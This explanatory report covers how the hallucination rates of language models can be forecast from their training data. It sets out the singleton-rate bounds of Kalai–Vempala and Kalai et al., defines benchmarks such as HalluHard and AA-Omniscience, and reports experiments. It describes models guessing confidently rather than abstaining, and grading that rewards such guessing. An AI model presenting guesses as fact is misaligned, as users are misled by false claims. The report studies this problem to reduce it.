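# Predicting hallucination in language models from their training data

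## What hallucination is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Most of what they produce about well-documented subjects is correct, but some of it is false and reads no differently. For example, a model may give a wrong date or cite an invented paper or court case. Researchers call this hallucination, which in this report means a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

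Developers normally learn how often a model hallucinates by testing it after training, and training a large model is slow and expensive. A forecast from the training data would come earlier and might also show which data to add or leave out. An initial difficulty is that researchers count hallucinations in several incompatible ways, so the same hundred answers can yield a rate of 30% or 75%.

### Errors about the world, errors about the prompt, and fiction

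Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the standard example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year.

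Birthdays make a good test case because they are arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from other facts. Someone who has learned the rules of spelling can make a fair attempt at an unfamiliar word, but no rule leads from a person's name to their birthday. A model can know the date only if it has learned it from text that states it.

Other errors contradict the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the question itself shows that the answer is 1. A summary that reverses the finding of the article it summarises is the same kind of error. The technical literature calls errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic hallucinations, and errors that contradict the training data or external reality extrinsic ones. The distinction matters for prediction because counting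 the facts in a training corpus may help predict errors about birthdays, but it can help little with letter-counting, which requires no stored fact beyond the spelling given in the prompt.

Deliberate fiction is not hallucination. If a user asks for a short story and the model makes up a birthday for the heroine, it has not presented the date as a fact about a real person. The same made-up birthday in a biography of a real person would be a hallucination, so a judge has to consider the task as well as the sentence.

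Some researchers define hallucination by whether a statement has support rather than whether it is true. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as a hallucination if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its prompt support it. This usually gives the same result as a test of truth, but the results differ when the training data contain a falsehood. If a model repeats a widespread error from its training data, the statement is false but supported. A definition based on truth counts it as a hallucination, while *HalluHard* classifies it separately as a fault in the training data. The paper also excludes reasoning errors such as bad arithmetic. However, a true statement with an invented source does count as a hallucination under its definition.

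### How training produces confident falsehoods

Language models are trained in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called a corpus. The resulting model, called the base model, can continue almost any text convincingly, but it has not yet been trained specifically to be a helpful assistant.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as several thousand questions with good answers. Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards some more than others.

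Abstention is an answer, such as "I don't know", that makes no factual claim. In the birthday test, the prompt explicitly invited abstention, and abstaining was the correct response for a model that lacked the date.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to outcomes match how often they occur. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it rains on about seventy of them. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, it can assign a probability of 1/365 to every date, which is perfectly calibrated, but if it then outputs one of those dates, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

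Pretraining partly explains why the model outputs a date at all. The corpus contains many sentences that give somebody's birthday, and from them the model learns what such a sentence looks like, with a name, a verb, a day and a month. But a particular private person's birthday may appear once or never, so the model learns the form of true statements without learning every fact needed to fill it. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. A model that always outputs "I don't know", or one that only reproduces documents from its corpus, would never err, but neither would achieve the aim of pretraining, which is to match the whole distribution of text. A model that comes close to that aim will generate new statements whose truth it cannot check. The paper relates the resulting error rate to the singleton rate, which is the number of facts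 seen exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain at this point, and several methods do reduce hallucination. But much of the grading that developers use encourages guessing, because it gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

### Missing knowledge and guessing

A hallucination about an arbitrary fact therefore usually requires two things. The model must lack the fact, and it must answer anyway. These are missing knowledge and guessing, and a simple piece of arithmetic connects them. Let accuracy be right answers divided by all questions asked. Let the error share be false answers divided by all questions asked, and let the guessing rate be false answers divided by false answers plus abstentions. If every answer is right, false or an abstention, then

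error share = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate.

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts from a corpus that the model will lack 40% of the facts on some test. That determines only the first factor. The error share could still range from zero, if the model always abstains when it lacks the fact, to 40%, if it never abstains.

The equation accounts exactly for the model's answers but only approximately describes what the model has learned. Lucky guesses count as right answers. A blind guess at a birthday is right only once in 365 times, but a model with no knowledge gets half of true-or-false questions right. A false answer may also come from a falsehood the model learned from the corpus, rather than from a gap in its knowledge. And a cautious model sometimes abstains on a question that it would have answered correctly under a different prompt.

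Training data should predict which facts a model lacks more easily than whether the model will guess at them. We can count the documents that state a fact. If none states a stranger's birthday, the model can't learn it, and if a thousand do, it probably will. Whether the model answers or abstains depends on much that is outside the corpus, including the rewards the developer applies later, the wording of the prompt and the settings in use. Fan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with and without "thinking", a mode in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. On short factual questions, it abstained significantly more often with thinking, especially on obscure facts, even though the pretraining corpus was the same. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

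The corpus is still relevant to guessing. In the same experiment, which used 350 questions, Fan and colleagues used identical question templates to compare two kinds of obscure item. Some were real but little known, such as works shown in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. The others were made-up artworks and paper titles. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and hallucinate about the real ones. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that a made-up title has no consistent presence in the training data, while an obscure real one appears often enough to make an answer seem possible but too rarely for the model to get it right. If that is correct, a forecaster cannot apply one guessing rate to every missing fact, because guessing would be most frequent for things the corpus mentions a handful of times.

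### One set of answers, three rates

Published hallucination rates nearly always use a count of false answers as the numerator, but they differ in the denominator. The first model in the table answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 falsely, and abstains on 10. The second model knows much more and hardly ever abstains.

| Measure | False answers divided by | 60 right, 30 false, 10 abstentions | 90 right, 9 false, 1 abstention |
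|---|---|---|---|
| Error share | all questions asked | 30% | 9% |
| Errors among attempted answers | right plus false answers | 33% | 9% |
| Guessing rate | false answers plus abstentions | 75% | 90% |

The second model's error share is less than a third of the first's, but its guessing rate is higher. Both comparisons are valid because the two measures have different uses. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the error share, which counts errors among attempted answers. A developer who wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer needs the guessing rate, which can stay the same while the model learns thousands of new facts.

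These figures mean little without the model's accuracy, because a model that abstained on every question would be useless but would have an error share and a guessing rate of zero.

The choice of questions affects the measured hallucination rate as much as the choice of denominator. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family reached a rate of about 1% without browsing on LongFact, which tests long answers about subjects with extensive web coverage. On HalluHard, whose questions deliberately target niche information, GPT-5 averaged 71.8%. Because rates for closely related models can differ by about 70 percentage points between tests, a forecast has to specify which questions it covers.

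### Rates on HalluHard

HalluHard is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the model under test answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt instructs the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims.

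In the legal, research and medical conversations, an automatic judge then breaks the responses into single claims. It searches the web for each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. The published rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the judge extracted and could verify. Abstentions make no claims and so are not counted, which makes the rate similar to the error rate among attempted answers, but with claims in place of questions. In the programming conversations, the judge looks for packages that do not exist, imports that fail and calls to functions that do not exist, and one such fault makes the entire response count as a hallucination. The headline figure averages the four subjects, so it mixes a rate per claim with a rate per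 response.

Fan and colleagues tested models from late 2025, which newer releases have since overtaken. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest figure in the study. GPT-5.2 with thinking fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search. At the high end, the small GPT-5-nano reached 85.1% without search.

The averages cover large differences between domains and between types of error. On research questions, web search cut the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 84.0% to 29.6%, but in programming the rate rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Search also reduced invented sources by a much larger proportion than invented content, since a model can find a real paper and still attribute to it a result that the paper does not contain. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, on research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from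 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators about content 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

The figures without search are the relevant ones for predicting hallucination from training data, because they depend on what the model has stored. But HalluHard requires long, detailed answers with citations, so a model could fail it even when it has stored the central fact correctly.

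### Rates on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience more closely matches the distinction between missing knowledge and guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) designed it for the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure both factual recall and how well models recognize gaps in their knowledge. The questions are short, cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and come from academic and industry sources. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, models answer them without tools, and another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

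Artificial Analysis publishes three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, rising with correct answers and falling with incorrect ones, while abstentions leave it unchanged. The company defines its "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This is the same as the guessing rate, except that it also counts partial answers in the denominator. In the example of 100 questions, it would be 75%, not 30%.

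At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, and Carbon's was the highest at 54.

Press reports have confused these figures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score. The rate of about 4% is Argon's. It means that Argon gave an incorrect answer to about one in twenty-five of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 4% of its answers are false.

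The published numbers also give a rough estimate of how many answers were incorrect. A net score of 0 means equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so the score should equal the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the 32% of questions it did not get right, was therefore roughly 70%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and between 4% and 5% incorrectly.

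| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect as a share of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has more knowledge than Carbon on this test but produces four or five times as many false answers. A forecaster who predicted perfectly which facts each model would lack, but assumed that both guess equally often when they lack a fact, would have wrongly expected Carbon to produce more false answers.

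Earlier results showed the same separation. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the leading position of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, 1%, because it hardly ever gave a wrong answer, but it was far from the top of the accuracy ranking.

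Models have improved on the test overall. When it launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro soon afterwards, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version. Later scores from version 1.1 are not directly comparable with these, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models themselves had not changed.

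### What "before training" can mean

A forecast made before training may refer to either of two moments, and the forecaster has very different evidence at each.

Before pretraining, there is no model to test. The forecaster has only the corpus, or a sample of it, and a plan for the model's size and training length. They can count how many times the corpus states a fact and estimate how many facts it states only once. The guessing rate is especially hard to estimate at this point, because the post-training that will shape it may be a year away and its designers may not have decided what to reward. Past models from the same developer offer some guidance, but the gap between Carbon and Fable 5.1 gives an idea of how wrong a forecast based on them can be if the developer changes its methods.

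Before fine-tuning, a forecaster can examine the starting model. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on several thousand questions and answers about its own products. It can first ask the model those questions, record which ones it already answers correctly, and see how often it guesses at the rest. It can also examine the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model uses to process text. Researchers can use these to compute a projection difference, which measures how far the new dataset's responses lean towards a trait such as hallucination compared with the model's own responses to the same prompts. The company is then forecasting a change from a baseline it has already measured, and it can check the forecast with one round of fine-tuning instead of a whole pretraining run.

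## Calculating a minimum error rate from facts seen once

Statisticians can use the facts that a corpus states exactly once to estimate how much it leaves out, even though nobody can list the missing facts. Under some further assumptions, this estimate gives a minimum error rate for a base model, which can be calculated without knowing the model's architecture.

### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

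In a corpus of ten statements, fact A might appear four times, fact B three times, and facts C, D and E once each. The missing mass is the probability that an eleventh statement from the same source would state a new fact.

We can estimate the missing mass from the ten statements by removing each in turn and checking whether the other nine contain the same fact. If we remove one of the four copies of A, three copies remain, so the removed statement added nothing new. If we remove C, D or E, no other statement matches it. Three of the ten removals therefore take out a fact that the other nine statements don't contain, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It equals the singleton rate, because both divide the number of facts seen once by the total number of statements.

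The estimate is very rough for ten statements but improves quickly with more. Kalai and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, which holds for any source that produces N independent samples. With a probability of at least 99%, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N) of the true missing mass. This margin is nearly 2 for ten samples, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1, but about 0.006 for a million.

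The singleton rate is easy to confuse with the share of distinct facts that appear only once. The singleton rate divides by the number of statements, so the small corpus, with three singletons in ten statements, has a rate of 3/10. Dividing by its five distinct facts would give 3/5. That figure is too high for the missing mass, which concerns the next statement, because the source states A and B so often that the next statement will probably be about one of them. The two figures can be much further apart in a large corpus. If a million statements cover 100,000 distinct facts, and 60,000 of those facts appear once, the singleton rate is 6%, but 60% of the distinct facts are singletons. Using the wrong denominator would then overestimate the missing mass tenfold. Kalai and colleagues' introduction discusses a case in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, which a reader could take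 either way, but their formal definition divides by the number of training examples.

Counting the facts that appear only once is much harder in natural text than in the ten-statement corpus, where it is obvious when two statements express the same fact. One birthday can appear in natural text in dozens of wordings.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the Good–Turing estimate to derive a minimum hallucination rate. One of their examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. People write many such posts, and hardly anyone repeats them.

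The calculation depends on several assumptions about the data. The training documents are independent samples from a single source that does not change. Each document contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. There are far more plausible false statements than true ones, which is reasonable for lunches, since for every meal somebody ate there are thousands of combinations of dish and restaurant they did not choose. Finally, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the corpus provides no reason to believe one unseen lunch over another.

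The argument itself is short. The source devotes some share of its output to facts that the corpus does not contain, and this share is the missing mass. A calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly the same total probability as the source does. But the model has no means of telling the true unseen statements from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. Almost all of that probability therefore falls on false statements. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

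hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually small. If false lunches outnumber true ones by a billion to one and there are a million documents, the terms total less than 0.01. The rest is the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala suggest imagining that half of all lunch posts are one of a kind, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it reports.

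Calibration here applies to meanings, not single words. To check it, one would group the statements to which the model gives the same probability, then compare that probability with how often, on average, the source produces each one. Miscalibration measures the total disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The distinction between meanings and words explains why older language models, which predicted each word from the two before it, could be well calibrated word by word and still hallucinate little. Most of their output was gibberish, so it made no plausible false claims.

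The bound also applies separately to each type of fact, and the minimum can differ greatly between types. References to research papers appear on authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes, so few are singletons and their minimum hallucination rate should be close to zero. However, a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that they have another cause, such as the limited capacity of a model that has to store many other things.

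Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, because real corpora contain falsehoods and real prompts can be misleading. If a model must make errors when it learns from perfect data, it should make at least as many with worse data. But the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true makes the task harder. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state a lunch that no document mentions. Kalai and Vempala allow some statements to be more likely than others, but their bound weakens as the differences grow.

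*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for some unseen statements, because it would make scientific discovery by a language model practically impossible. The paper supposes that the training data make some unseen statements, such as the formula of a possible new material, fairly likely but not certain to be true. If each of these statements has a 50% chance of being true, a model that makes them will on average produce one discovery per hallucination. If the chances are between 10% and 20%, it will produce between one discovery per nine hallucinations and one per four. In fields with such statements, the singleton rate indicates roughly how often a calibrated model makes new statements, only some of which are false. It is a better guide to errors about birthdays, which can't be predicted from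 patterns in the data.

### From generating statements to classifying them

The 2023 bound covers a model that generates text without a prompt and never abstains. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended it to prompts and abstentions using a different argument. They showed that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and that a model that would classify them badly must also generate errors.

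The classifier takes a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn from the source of the training data. The other half are errors, drawn at random from all plausible errors. To turn the language model into a classifier, look up the probability that it gives to each item. If there are E possible errors, the classifier accepts an item as valid when this probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. For a model without prompts,

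error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration.

The factor of two arises slightly differently for each of the two possible mistakes. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the language model gives it a probability of more than 1/E. That statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because the E errors split half the test equally. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classification error.

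Suppose the valid statements that the classifier rejects make up 10% of the test. Only half of the test consists of valid statements, so the source produces the rejected ones 20% of the time. A calibrated model also gives about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The valid statements among them can account for little of this, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore go to errors.

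Miscalibration has a narrower meaning here than in the 2023 bound. It is the difference between how often the model produces a statement above the 1/E threshold and how often the source does. A developer could estimate it by sampling from both and comparing the shares of statements above the threshold.

The bound can be very close to the true error rate. For example, a model might give every possible date of a stranger's birthday a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies the errors correctly and the valid statement incorrectly, so its classification error is 1/2. Miscalibration is zero because neither the model nor the source produces any date above the threshold. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

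Miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate, but not necessarily the actual error rate. Suppose an overconfident model always answers 3 July, and that date is wrong. All of the model's output is above the threshold and none of the source's is, so miscalibration is 1 and the bound falls to zero, even though the model is wrong every time.

The same reasoning covers errors unrelated to missing facts. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that predicts each word from the previous two and has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model cannot use the pronoun at the start because its prediction depends only on "out of". If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must make an error at least half of the time. This is true however much text it was trained on, and counting singletons would not reveal this kind of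 error.

### The bound worked out for birthdays

Kalai and colleagues calculate a minimum error rate from a corpus by applying the result to arbitrary facts. In their model, each prompt, such as a question about one person's birthday, has a single correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all other prompts. The training data consist of N prompts with responses. Each response is either the correct answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. A singleton is a prompt that appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know".

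Their Theorem 2 has two parts. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

There is also an efficient method that produces a perfectly calibrated model for which, again with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate ÷ (largest number of wrong answers to any prompt + 1) + 13/√N.

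A model can't learn anything from training about an answer that the data don't contain, so we can treat the answers to all unseen prompts as if they were picked at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, its classification error on those prompts will average 1/2. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 1 on the unseen prompts, so the overall error rate is at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

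Suppose a corpus contains a million birthday statements, with a singleton rate of 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the sample-size term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or about 0.118. This leaves a minimum error rate of about 0.08 minus miscalibration. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the sample-size term falls to 0.015, and the minimum rises to about 0.18 minus miscalibration.

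| Birthday statements (N) | Sample-size term in the lower bound | Lower bound before subtracting miscalibration | Upper bound for the calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | below zero | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The singleton rate is the same in every row. The minimum rises with N because a larger sample needs a smaller allowance for an unlucky sample, not because larger corpora cause more errors. At this singleton rate, the minimum is positive only if there are more than about 300,000 birthday statements. N counts only statements of the relevant type, so even a corpus of billions of documents may contain too few statements about a rare type of fact to give a positive minimum.

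The upper bound shows that the minimum error rate for calibrated models in this setting cannot be much higher. The method behind it memorizes every answer in the training data. On an unseen prompt, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so a calibrated model with a perfect memory should err at roughly that rate. The upper bound does not apply to real models, because they forget some of their training data.

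The theorem concerns the error share, as defined in the previous section, when each prompt is as common in the test as in the source, so Einstein's birthday comes up often and a stranger's rarely. A benchmark that asks about each person once, or deliberately selects obscure people, will usually produce a higher error share than this calculation suggests. Abstentions in the corpus count towards N but cannot be singletons, so a source that often answers "I don't know" has a lower minimum error rate. A calibrated model trained on that source will also abstain more often.

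### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, so they are informative only for a model that is reasonably well calibrated. The usual pretraining objective, cross-entropy, gives a reason to expect good calibration. It penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next.

Suppose the model gives a total probability of 70% to statements above the threshold, but the source produces such statements only 60% of the time. Scaling their probabilities down to total 60%, and the rest up to total 40%, would reduce the average penalty by about 0.023. If the model's total were too low, scaling it up would help instead. Kalai and colleagues prove that miscalibration, in their narrow sense, equals the rate at which the penalty starts to change under such a rescaling. If miscalibration is above zero, a simple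 rescaling would still reduce the penalty, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end pretraining with little miscalibration.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning from words to meanings and tested it. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and similar replies make up 70% of the samples, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated by this measure if its most common answer is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

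Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Models post-trained to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers propose that training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is feasible for a short reply about a capital city, but much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation that the model has yet to carry out. They fully prove only one of the three steps in this explanation, though the experiments agree with its predictions.

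These results make it reasonable to assume low miscalibration for a base model that gives short answers, although Nakkiran and colleagues measure miscalibration differently from Theorem 2. The assumption is much less reasonable for a finished assistant. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after pretraining and clearly worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

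### How a model that abstains escapes the bound

A model can avoid errors altogether if it gives up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe an easily built system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither can supply the answer.

The birthday example shows why this doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose that the source always gives a date, and that 20% of its birthday statements concern people absent from the corpus. A model that memorizes every date it has seen and abstains on everyone else makes no errors. But it abstains with probability 1 on those 20% of prompts, where the source abstains with probability 0, so its miscalibration is 0.20. Subtracting this from the singleton rate leaves a minimum error rate of zero. Each percentage point of error that the model avoids by abstaining adds one percentage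 point of miscalibration.

The bound is therefore a prediction about base models. Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, and they expect post-training to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. Applying the singleton rate directly to a finished assistant assumes that post-training did not change the model's tendency to guess.

### Innovation and the effect of more data

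Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether the argument needs calibration. They replace it with a simpler property, the model's innovation rate, which is the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

If all training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because its false statements cannot have come from the data. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse almost always holds. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen statements. A model that innovates will hallucinate with a probability of at least 1 − K/U. For any failure probability d above K/U, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate × (1 − K/(dU)), with a probability of at least 1 − d. If there are a million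 unseen statements for every true one and d is 1%, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

A model cannot avoid these errors by changing how it distributes probability over unseen statements. Nearly all of the statements are false, and the model has no basis for picking out a true one, so concentrating its probability on a single statement will almost certainly produce an error too.

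The size of the corpus does not appear in this result. In the Kalai–Vempala framework, the bound based on the same two assumptions includes an error term that grows with the number of documents. That bound falls below zero for a large enough corpus, which left open the possibility that more data alone could eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala ruled this out only by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency, an assumption Das and Srivastava do not need. A larger corpus reduces hallucination only to the extent that it makes the model innovate less.

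More data usually reduces the missing mass, though often slowly. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data a constant share of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset. This is a share of distinct items (3/5 in the ten-statement corpus), and it can stay constant while the singleton rate falls. For example, suppose half of all distinct facts are always singletons and the number of distinct facts grows with the square root of the corpus size. A corpus 100 times larger then has ten times as many singletons, so the singleton rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

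Innovation is harder to use for forecasting because it can only be measured after the model is trained. Das and Srivastava connect the innovation rate to the missing mass, but the link involves dividing by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 0.20, the guaranteed innovation rate of a calibrated model is about two in ten million, which is far too low to be useful. The Kalai–Vempala bound and Theorem 2 are still better for forecasts made before training.

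The evidence on real text is also limited. Das and Srivastava trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. They asked human and AI judges whether each output could be a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that the judges rejected. But a made-up review can pass this test without being true, so the experiment mostly measures whether the text makes sense. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it, so a correct sum that nobody has ever written down would count as a hallucination.

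The same framework applies to retrieval, which lets a model look up documents while it answers. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents as additional training data. The combined system has more information, but it will still hallucinate if it makes statements that go beyond that information.

A separate body of theory studies the trade-off between avoiding errors and covering a wide range of valid statements. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a valid string not yet shown. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) summarize the main earlier results in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that for any countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), an algorithm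 can eventually stop making errors. But their algorithm might cover only a negligible part of the language. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found one that covers at least half, which is the most that any algorithm can guarantee. Panigrahi and colleagues study larger collections and algorithms that never stop making errors. For every error rate above zero and every level of coverage up to one half, they construct a collection for which an algorithm can achieve both but no algorithm can improve on either, even by giving up the other entirely. Because these collections are mathematical constructions, the theory doesn't provide an error rate for an actual corpus.

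### Is hallucination inevitable?

Journalists and some researchers have concluded from a different proof that nobody can eliminate hallucination. In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to show that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design and training data. The proof resembles Georg Cantor's argument that nobody can list all the real numbers. Every model is a computer program, so one can in principle list all possible models. One can then go through the list, returning to each model infinitely often, and each time define the correct answer to a new question so that the model gets it wrong.

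In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version. But they object that an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many prompts, yet hardly any user would see an error. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some advance knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They conclude that if a real model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the limits of computation.

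Their result does not show that any existing corpus is large enough, and it is compatible with the Kalai–Vempala bound. Both results allow errors about arbitrary facts to become rare once the training data cover nearly everything people will ask about. The inevitability proof also fails if "I don't know" always counts as an acceptable answer, since a model could then abstain every time. A forecaster can use the singleton rate to choose between two corpora, but not the computability theorem, because it applies equally to every corpus.

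## Experiments that vary the share of facts seen once

The Kalai–Vempala bound gives a minimum error rate, but a trained model's error rate could be close to that minimum or far above it. To find out how closely error rates follow the singleton rate in practice, researchers have trained models on data with different singleton rates and compared the results. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) was the first systematic study of this kind, and a revised version in February 2026 added more models.

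### Film facts in bigram models

Most of their experiments use bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. These models are too simple for practical use, but researchers can calculate their probabilities exactly.

Miao and Kearns took 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. For every fact they drew a number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts many copies and most facts few. They then drew 5,000 statements at random from all the copies as the training set. The Pareto distribution's shape parameter controls how unequally the copies are distributed. If a few facts have most of the copies, they are drawn repeatedly and few facts appear exactly once. Spreading the copies more evenly makes most of the drawn facts appear only once.

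Each trained model then generated 5,000 statements, and any statement not among the 20,000 true facts counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose almost linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% at a singleton rate of zero to about 45% at 80%. In the 2026 version, which covers singleton rates up to 100%, the hallucination rate reached about 50%.

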